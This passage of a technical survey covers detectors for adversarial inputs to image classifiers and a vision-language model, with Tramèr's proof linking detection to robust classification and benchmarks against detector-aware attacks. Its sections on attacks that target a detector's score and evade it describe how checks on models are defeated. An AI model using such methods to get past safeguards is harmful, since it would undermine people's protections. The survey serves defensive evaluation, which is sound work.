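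The graphs are also slow to compute. Ben Hmida and Khan measured 16 to 21 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, although elsewhere their paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the current version for after-the-fact audits rather than for systems that must answer quickly.

### Shaking the picture

Other detectors disturb the system slightly and measure its response. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, add random noise to an image and measure how much the neurons' outputs change. They call this the neuron coverage change rate, although it compares the outputs directly and does not count activated neurons. They expected larger changes for adversarial inputs because they assumed these lie close to a decision boundary.

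The overall change was larger on average for adversarial inputs, but the two groups overlapped. Pu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the changes in individual neurons, using a mixture of FGSM, PGD and JSMA inputs. The table shows the classifier's ROC-AUC. The training mixture did not include Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | ImageNet, ResNet-101 |
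|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.99% | 97.88% |
| PGD | 98.91% | 97.66% |
| JSMA | 91.03% | 94.15% |
| Carlini–Wagner (new) | 99.64% | 99.04% |
| DeepFool (new) | 99.04% | 99.17% |

The detector did best on the two new attacks. Both search for the smallest change that changes the prediction, so this result fits the assumption about boundaries. The detector was weakest on JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. Pu and colleagues think random noise spread over the whole image is poorly suited to detecting that kind of change.

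The result for PGD is harder to explain, because PGD can push a picture far past the boundary. Pu and colleagues ran the attacks with a software library's default settings and do not state the budgets, so their PGD inputs may have stopped close to the boundary. They also give no false-positive rates, and they leave measuring the method's running time to future work.

### Shaking the network

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, perturb the model's weights rather than the image. Their detector does not read activations, because they wanted a signal that an attacker could not evade by imitating normal activations. It needs a set of trusted clean images and checks whether perturbing the weights changes the model's response to a new image in the same way as it does for the trusted ones.

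The software repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights. Each step follows the gradient that lowers the loss on clean pictures, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. After each step, the software records the loss on every trusted picture and on the new one, treating the label the network originally gave as correct. The score is the average correlation between the new picture's losses and those of the trusted pictures.

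Suppose a trusted picture has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after three steps. A new picture with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with it, so the two seem to depend on the same weights. A picture with losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of −0.5, and a detector would flag it as suspicious if it matched the other trusted pictures just as badly.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method's ROC-AUC was 98.2% for PGD, 97.2% for AutoAttack, 88.8% for Square Attack and 88.0% for FGSM. The method is not trained on any adversarial inputs, so these results are more impressive than similar ones from a detector trained on the attack it is tested on.

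However, these results come from a version that scores all the test pictures together. It places trusted and test pictures on a map according to their correlations and measures each test picture's distance to the ten nearest trusted ones. Adversarial inputs that behave alike can then form their own group, which helps expose them. A service that must judge each picture as it arrives does not get this benefit. In the researchers' main experiments, on hidden triggers planted in a network during training, judging pictures one at a time lowered the average effectiveness rating from 0.97 to 0.93. The researchers do not report the corresponding drop for adversarial inputs or any false-positive rate.

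The map also leaves out comparisons between pictures with the same predicted label, because such pictures tend to produce similar responses whatever they show. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an altered cat labelled "truck" depends on the same weights as real trucks, as the account based on non-robust features suggests.

### Sparse features in vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which detects adversarial inputs to models that answer questions about pictures. Like the method of Gorton and Lewis, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active for each patch of the picture. The protected model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model with public weights.

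The autoencoder itself trains without adversarial inputs, but choosing the features to watch requires some. For each feature and picture, the researchers calculate

(highest activation in any patch) × log(1 + number of patches where the feature is active)

They average this over 100 adversarial and 800 clean pictures and keep the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages. The detector then counts how many of the 256 are active in a typical patch of a new picture. They set the threshold at the count that 2% of 100 clean pictures exceed, so about two pictures determine it.

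The detector was tested against three attacks that build perturbations on other models and rely on transfer to make the protected model describe a different picture. Combining the counts from three layers worked best. This combined detector found 97% of adversarial inputs on average when the test pictures came from the same collection as the chosen features.

The harder test used a third collection, which contains medical pictures rather than everyday photographs like those in NIPS17 and LLaVA. The table gives the results for FOA-Attack, one of the two stronger attacks, with 100 adversarial and 100 clean pictures in each test. The numbers of clean pictures flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall. The simpler detector compares a picture's raw activations in the same three layers with the average activations for clean and adversarial pictures.

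| Set up on → tested on | SAEgis: adversarial found | SAEgis: clean flagged | Simpler detector: adversarial found | Simpler detector: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | 92 | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| LLaVA → medical | 93 | 2 | 100 | 43 |
| Medical → NIPS17 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 78 |
| Medical → LLaVA | 99 | 16 | 99 or 100 | about 96 |

SAEgis held up much better than the simpler detector, but its false-positive rate still rose from the intended 2% to 16% or 22% when it was moved from medical images to everyday photographs. A threshold set on clean images therefore does little to guarantee the false-positive rate on a different kind of image.

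With features chosen on the oldest attack, the detector found only 28% to 58% of the inputs from the two newer attacks when it used a single layer between the vision and language parts, but 90% to 99% when it used the three layers together. The simpler detector did about as well with three layers, so the sparse features seem to help more with new kinds of pictures than with new attacks. The researchers had also used FOA-Attack when they selected the layers, so that attack was not entirely new to the detector.

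Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector for CLIP-style models uses the model's outputs. It compares an image with a fixed list of general captions and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is shifted or blurred slightly. A small classifier, trained on inputs from the PGD attack, uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not. Across three datasets and three versions of the model, its ROC-AUC on four other attacks ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. The lowest values were for an attack that bends the image instead of changing its colours.

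Two detectors with high ROC-AUCs can catch quite different shares of adversarial inputs at the same false-positive rate. In one of their comparisons, on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the full detector had a ROC-AUC of 98.7% and caught 92.9% of adversarial inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. A version with fewer measurements had a ROC-AUC of 94.7% but caught only 74.1% at that false-positive rate.

Using the model's confidence alone to flag adversarial inputs gave erratic results. For one version of the model under a Carlini–Wagner attack, flagging low-confidence answers gave a ROC-AUC of 58.3% on STL-10, another ten-class dataset, compared with 97.5% for the detector. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same rule reached 99.5% and the detector 91.7%, even though the detector had been trained on that attack.

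### Replacing the network under a detector

A detector that reads activations is specific to one network. If the developer replaces the classifier, the new network may have a different number of activations, and even those in matching positions will represent different features. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to carry over what the old detector had learned.

Their detector condenses the activations from each of four stages of the network into 128 numbers, links the four stages according to how similar these numbers are, and classifies the resulting small graph. For a new network, they keep the part that judges the graph and retrain only the part that condenses the activations. They also correct the new network's numbers v_new by comparing them with the old network's numbers v_old for the same picture:

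v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

R is a small trained network, and the tanh function keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, so no number can shift by more than 0.1. The old classifier must run alongside the new one to supply v_old, which adds a full pass through a second network for every picture.

All the published scores come from tests against attackers who also targeted the detector. In these tests, the old detector had a ROC-AUC of 30% on new networks without adaptation, compared with 87.7% after adaptation and 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. A developer who upgrades a classifier without adapting the detector could therefore have a detector that ranks clean pictures as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

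### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged input is to issue a warning instead of a label, as Pu and colleagues' system does. Every false alarm then leaves a clean picture without a label. If a classifier is 95% accurate and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures, regardless of whether their labels are right, about 90% of clean pictures receive a correct label. That loss of nearly 5 points is not far below the average loss of 7.59 points that Bunzel found for robust networks.

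A person can look at the flagged pictures instead. At ten seconds each, reviewing the 5,090 alarms in the earlier example would take about 14 hours. The perturbation may be invisible, so the reviewer often could not confirm an attack but could still supply the right label.

A second classifier can check a flagged picture faster than a person can, but a perturbation that changes one network's prediction often changes another's in the same way, so agreement between the two classifiers is weak evidence that the picture is harmless.

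When a detector flags an input to DeepProv's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, DeepProv replaces the activations of selected neurons with values typical of clean images, leaving the weights unchanged. Repairs designed for PGD raised accuracy on PGD inputs from 3.1% to 63.3% but lowered accuracy on SPSA inputs from 24.1% to 20.0%, so a repair designed for one attack can reduce accuracy on another. Across the six versions of the repair, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

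A flag can also trigger a slower and more careful check. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that takes little compute, with a low threshold, and then their own method. Their method took about 0.12 seconds per picture when it processed 12,000 pictures together on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 pictures would take more than three hours.

Suppose the first detector catches 99 of the 100 adversarial pictures and flags 10% of the clean ones. It then sends 10,089 pictures to the slower second detector, which can check them in about 20 minutes. If the second detector catches 95% of the adversarial pictures it receives and flags 5% of the clean ones, it raises about 94 correct alarms and 500 false ones, a tenth of the false alarms it would raise alone. This assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Keenan and colleagues expect their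 signal to differ from activation-based ones, but they have not yet measured by how much.

### Flags without an attack

Scores that measure distance from the training data will also flag clean pictures that are unlike that data. Keenan and colleagues tested a variant of their method on a CIFAR-10 network, using pictures from other collections. It separated these from ordinary test pictures with a ROC-AUC of 85.2% when the collections were similar to CIFAR-10 and 93.9% when they were very different. The Mahalanobis distance scored 84.2% and 89.7%, and low confidence alone scored 88.0% and 90.7%.

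Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the check is for. A photograph of a house number has no correct label in CIFAR-10, so a developer who wants to avoid wrong answers would welcome the flag, but someone investigating attacks would have to discard it. It may be possible to tell the causes apart. When Keenan and colleagues mapped several kinds of picture from one network together, clean pictures, adversarial inputs and house numbers formed separate groups within the network's classes.

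When the network mislabels a clean image, the activation trace may fall between two classes, far from the typical traces of either, and a distance score will flag it. But the trace may also be typical of the wrong class, in which case the score will miss the error. In Weiss and Tonella's tests, low confidence was a better indicator of mistakes than distance scores were.

Detectors trained on clean and adversarial examples, such as NeuroTrace and NCCR, are less predictable on unfamiliar pictures, because their training doesn't cover them. To find out what such a detector responds to, a tester could report separately how often it flags clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly, clean pictures that the classifier mislabels, pictures from outside the training classes, and pictures with harmless noise as strong as the attack.

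## Detection when the attacker knows the detector

Most published detectors have failed against attackers who knew about them. The high true-positive rates in the previous section are weak evidence of security because nearly all of them were measured on attacks not designed to evade the detector.

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to a distance ε can build from it a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2, although running that classifier may take an impractical amount of computation. This limits how much easier detection can be than robust classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with a picture, while a robust classifier has to recover the right label.

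### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a picture x with correct label y if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the unaltered picture x the label y.
- For every picture within distance ε of x, it either returns y or rejects.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The share of pictures that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with detection.

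The new classifier never rejects. Given a picture that an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

1. It runs the original system and returns the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects the picture, it searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and returns that picture's label.
3. If no such picture exists, it guesses.

Suppose each picture is a single number, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The system answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust for ε = 8 because an attacker would have to move the cat by 9 to get the answer "dog". Now suppose the attacker can move the cat by at most 4, and moves it to 3.5. The system rejects 3.5, so the classifier searches within 4 of it, from −0.5 to 7.5. The only accepted points in that range lie between −0.5 and 1, and all are labelled "cat". If the attacker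 could move the cat to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might return either label.

The general proof works the same way. Let the system be robust on x at distance ε, and let an attacker move x by at most ε/2. If the system accepts the altered picture, its label must be y. If it rejects the picture, the search will find at least one accepted picture, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered picture. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered picture and therefore within ε of x, where the system is robust, so its label must be y. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

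Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. If an attacker could move x by at most ε and still get a wrong label accepted, every picture within ε/2 of the altered one would have that wrong label, including the picture halfway back to x. But the halfway picture is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is robust, so it must have the correct label. In the example, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5 would produce a detector that rejects everything from 1 to 9.

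Ignoring computation, allowing a classifier to reject inputs doubles the perturbation size it can withstand. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees match this closely. In 2020, the best guaranteed robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a later system that could reject inputs had a guaranteed 37% at 8/255.

### What the inefficiency does to the conclusion

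For a real network, step 2 requires searching a region with thousands of dimensions, and no known method is sure to find an accepted picture in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical classifier, and it does not rule out a fast robust detector for a task that has no fast robust classifier.

The construction needs no extra training data, because it adds computation only when a picture arrives. A claim of robust detection therefore implies that robust classification is possible with the same data, given unlimited computation at that stage. Tramèr saw little reason to expect that extra computation to help much. Other researchers had proved that, on one artificial task, robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, so the difficulty lay in new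 pictures.

This part of the argument is less certain than the proof. The best CIFAR-10 scores since then have come from networks trained on millions of synthetic pictures, which are products of computation. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation after an input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger than any fixed model. However, they built the tasks for the proof, and the tasks are generative, meaning that one input can have many valid answers. The result therefore doesn't show how much extra computation would help with labelling photographs.

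### Fourteen claims compared with the best classifiers

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most of them came with a false-positive rate (FPR) and a true-positive rate (TPR), from which he estimated

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − FPR − (1 − TPR) − clean error rate

The estimate is cautious because it counts twice any picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags. He then compared each result with the best classifier of the time at half the perturbation budget. The table shows seven of the 14.

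| Detector | Pictures and budget | Implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
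| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any then known, usually by a wide margin, but none of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough. The Mahalanobis result would still be a breakthrough today, because no CIFAR-10 network on the current leaderboard reaches 81%, even at the smaller budget of 8/255.

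The comparison cannot prove a claim false. It also treats the published rates as estimates for the worst possible attack, although most of the 14 papers had tested only a few fixed attacks. But a detector must withstand the worst attack to provide security, and as worst-case estimates, the published rates were implausible before anyone tried to break the detectors.

One of the 14 papers did test against attackers who knew its detector, but its results were still too good to be credible. On MNIST it allowed perturbations with an L2 length of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that much change could replace one digit with another, and no detector could flag the result.

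### A verifier trained against detector-aware attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector more carefully in *Learning to Verify* (November 2026). They left a ResNet-18 classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, to check its answers.

They divided the training pictures into four parts and used 20% of the pictures to build an activation signature for each class. From the classifier's late layers, they kept up to 256 activations that best separated real members of the class from adversarial inputs that the classifier had wrongly assigned to it. The signature stores each activation's typical value and spread in clean pictures.

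The verifier started as a copy of the classifier and went through adversarial training on another 50% of the pictures. For each picture, the software used seven steps of projected gradient descent to look for an altered version, within 8/255 of the original, that fooled the classifier, was hard for the verifier to classify and had activations close to the signature of the wrong class. The verifier then learned to give the altered picture its original label, to label clean pictures correctly and to match the classifier's probabilities on clean pictures.

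Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 15% of the pictures to choose the best version of the verifier and the last 15% to set the thresholds. At run time the system needs neither signatures nor hidden activations. Its score is

1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 20%, the score is 0.8. Each predicted class has its own threshold, and 95% of the clean calibration pictures with that label score below it. On new clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the false-positive rate was 5.55%.

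The tests used 1,000 successful adversarial inputs per attack and training run, all from attackers who took the verifier into account. The table gives the share caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, averaged over three runs.

| Pictures | L-infinity 8/255, PGD | L2 3.0, Carlini–Wagner style |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

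Two other L-infinity attacks, which the verifier was not trained on, gave nearly the same results as PGD. The verifier was almost useless against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The change of norm may not be the only reason. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation within 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 attack could also make perturbations much larger than those the verifier had trained on. Picture size might explain the opposite result on STL-10, whose original pictures are 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, an 8/255 perturbation can have an L2 length of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight. The verifier took about four times as long per picture on STL-10, which suggests that the experiment used larger pictures there.

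Simpler detectors did far worse on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targeted each detector's score. The last column gives the share of adversarial inputs each detector accepted at its working threshold.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| Small classifier on activations | 3.0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6% | 0% | 100% |
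| Energy (a score from all the logits) | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Highest class probability | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

Reversing the rule of a detector with a ROC-AUC near zero would not help, because the attacker would know about that as well.

The verifier's advantage comes from adversarial training, not from the signatures. Removing adversarial training cut its ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 from 81.7% to 1.0%. When the signatures were removed instead, the average ROC-AUC rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the share of adversarial inputs accepted fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures mainly helped the verifier label clean images correctly. These results offer little support for activation checks, since the signatures are the part of the method based on activations, and they slightly weakened detection.

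The verifier could also replace the classifier. On its own, it labelled 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. If false alarms fall evenly on right and wrong answers, the combined system labels about 88% of clean pictures correctly, only a few percentage points more than the verifier alone.

### How much an attack's strength matters

Attacks described as "detector-aware" vary widely in strength. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector for CLIP-style models had a ROC-AUC of about 99% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that ignored it. Against attacks that targeted it, it averaged 79.3%, compared with 69.3% for a Mahalanobis distance. The verifier study measured 0.6% for a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The two experiments used different networks, but a gap this large suggests that their attacks also differed in strength.

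GraphRectify, which carries a detector over to a new network, had a ROC-AUC of 83.6% against a single-step attack and 91.2% against a 100-step attack. Both attacks took the detector into account. More steps should not make an attack easier to detect, so the longer one probably missed some of the detector's weaknesses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did confirm that the attacks fooled the classifier, whose accuracy fell to 9%. At a fixed threshold, the detector was right only 70.8% of the time, despite its overall ROC-AUC of 87.7%.

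### Detection with a guarantee

A mathematical guarantee removes the dependence on the tester's skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive one from the margin q, the gap between a picture's two highest logits, and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the logits can move per unit of change in the picture. To turn a "cat" with margin q(x) into a "dog" with margin q(x + δ), an attacker has to close the first gap and open the second. For L2 perturbations, this requires

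q(x) + q(x + δ) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

Margins are never negative, so successful adversarial inputs within the budget ε have margins of at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that flags every input with a margin up to that value catches all of them, however the attacker made them.

The detector also rejects clean pictures that have small margins. On a CIFAR-10 network with L = 1, it rejected 10.5% of clean pictures at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at the usual budget of 0.5 and 95% at a budget of 1.

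Tramèr's factor of two applies here too, so the detector could use half the threshold, or √2 · L · ε / 2. If it accepted a clean picture, that picture's margin would be above this value, so any successful adversarial version would have a margin below it and the detector would flag it. The guarantee would no longer cover clean pictures that the detector rejects. At a budget of 1, the detector would reject 58.5% of clean pictures instead of 95%.

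For ordinary networks, known values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value around each picture. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this version rejected every successful attack in the main tests, but at a budget of 0.5 it also rejected about 93% of clean pictures. The guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of the adversarial inputs, and checking whether it covers a particular input requires the unaltered original, which an operator does not have. For one detector, adversarially training the classifier reduced the share of clean pictures rejected at that budget from 93.6% to 32.2%, so much of the protection again came from making the classifier more robust.

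### Where a detector is still useful

When errors are accidental, no attacker is adapting to the detector. A camera fault, fog or a picture from outside the training classes can produce unusual activations, and the ROC-AUCs from ordinary tests are relevant to these cases. The developer should still compare the detector with a check that flags low-confidence predictions, which is often better at finding simple misclassifications.

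A detector can also stop attackers who have no access to it, such as someone who reuses perturbations made for another network. This protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know how the detector works, and it weakens if the attacker can try repeatedly. The verifier accepted 57.2% of adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker with two tries would have an 82% chance of getting at least one input through. A service could limit this by blocking an account after one flag, but it would also block about one honest user in 18 on their first picture.

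In the third case, rejecting an input does little harm. Zhang and colleagues give three examples: a content filter can send a flagged upload to a human reviewer, a face-recognition gate can ask for a second proof of identity, and a self-driving car can make a safe stop. These systems can tolerate different rates of false alarms. Asking one visitor in ten for a passcode is a nuisance, but a car that stops for one clean picture in ten is unusable. Rejection may even help an attacker whose aim is to stop the car.

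### What a credible claim has to report

Taken together, these studies suggest the following minimum for anyone who claims that a detector resists informed attackers:

- **The attacker.** State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Attack the detector directly, with methods it did not train on and under more than one norm, and attack each competing detector through its own score.
- **The attacks.** Report how often they fool the classifier, and check that every perturbation stays within the budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did both for the verifier: the attacks succeeded at least 96.4% of the time, with no violations.
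- **The threshold.** Set it on clean pictures that played no part in building the score. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use separate clean pictures to fit the detector, to scale its scores and to set the threshold. Their rule keeps the expected false-positive rate on new clean pictures of the same kind at or below the target.
- **The rates.** Give the true-positive rate at a low, measured false-positive rate, not only a ROC-AUC.
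- **Any guarantee.** Give the share of adversarial inputs that it covers separately from the share caught in tests, together with the share of clean pictures rejected.
- **The whole system.** Report robust accuracy with detection, and compare it with the best classifier at half the budget.

On CIFAR-10, the verifier's classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean pictures, and the verifier flags 5.6% of clean pictures and accepts 57.2% of adversarial inputs. From these figures, Tramèr's estimate gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 30% at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. Classifiers had reached 79% at 4/255 by 2022, so the verifier's claim is plausible. The verifier still offers far less protection than the top network on the leaderboard, which has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting any pictures, though that network is larger and was trained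 on far more data.
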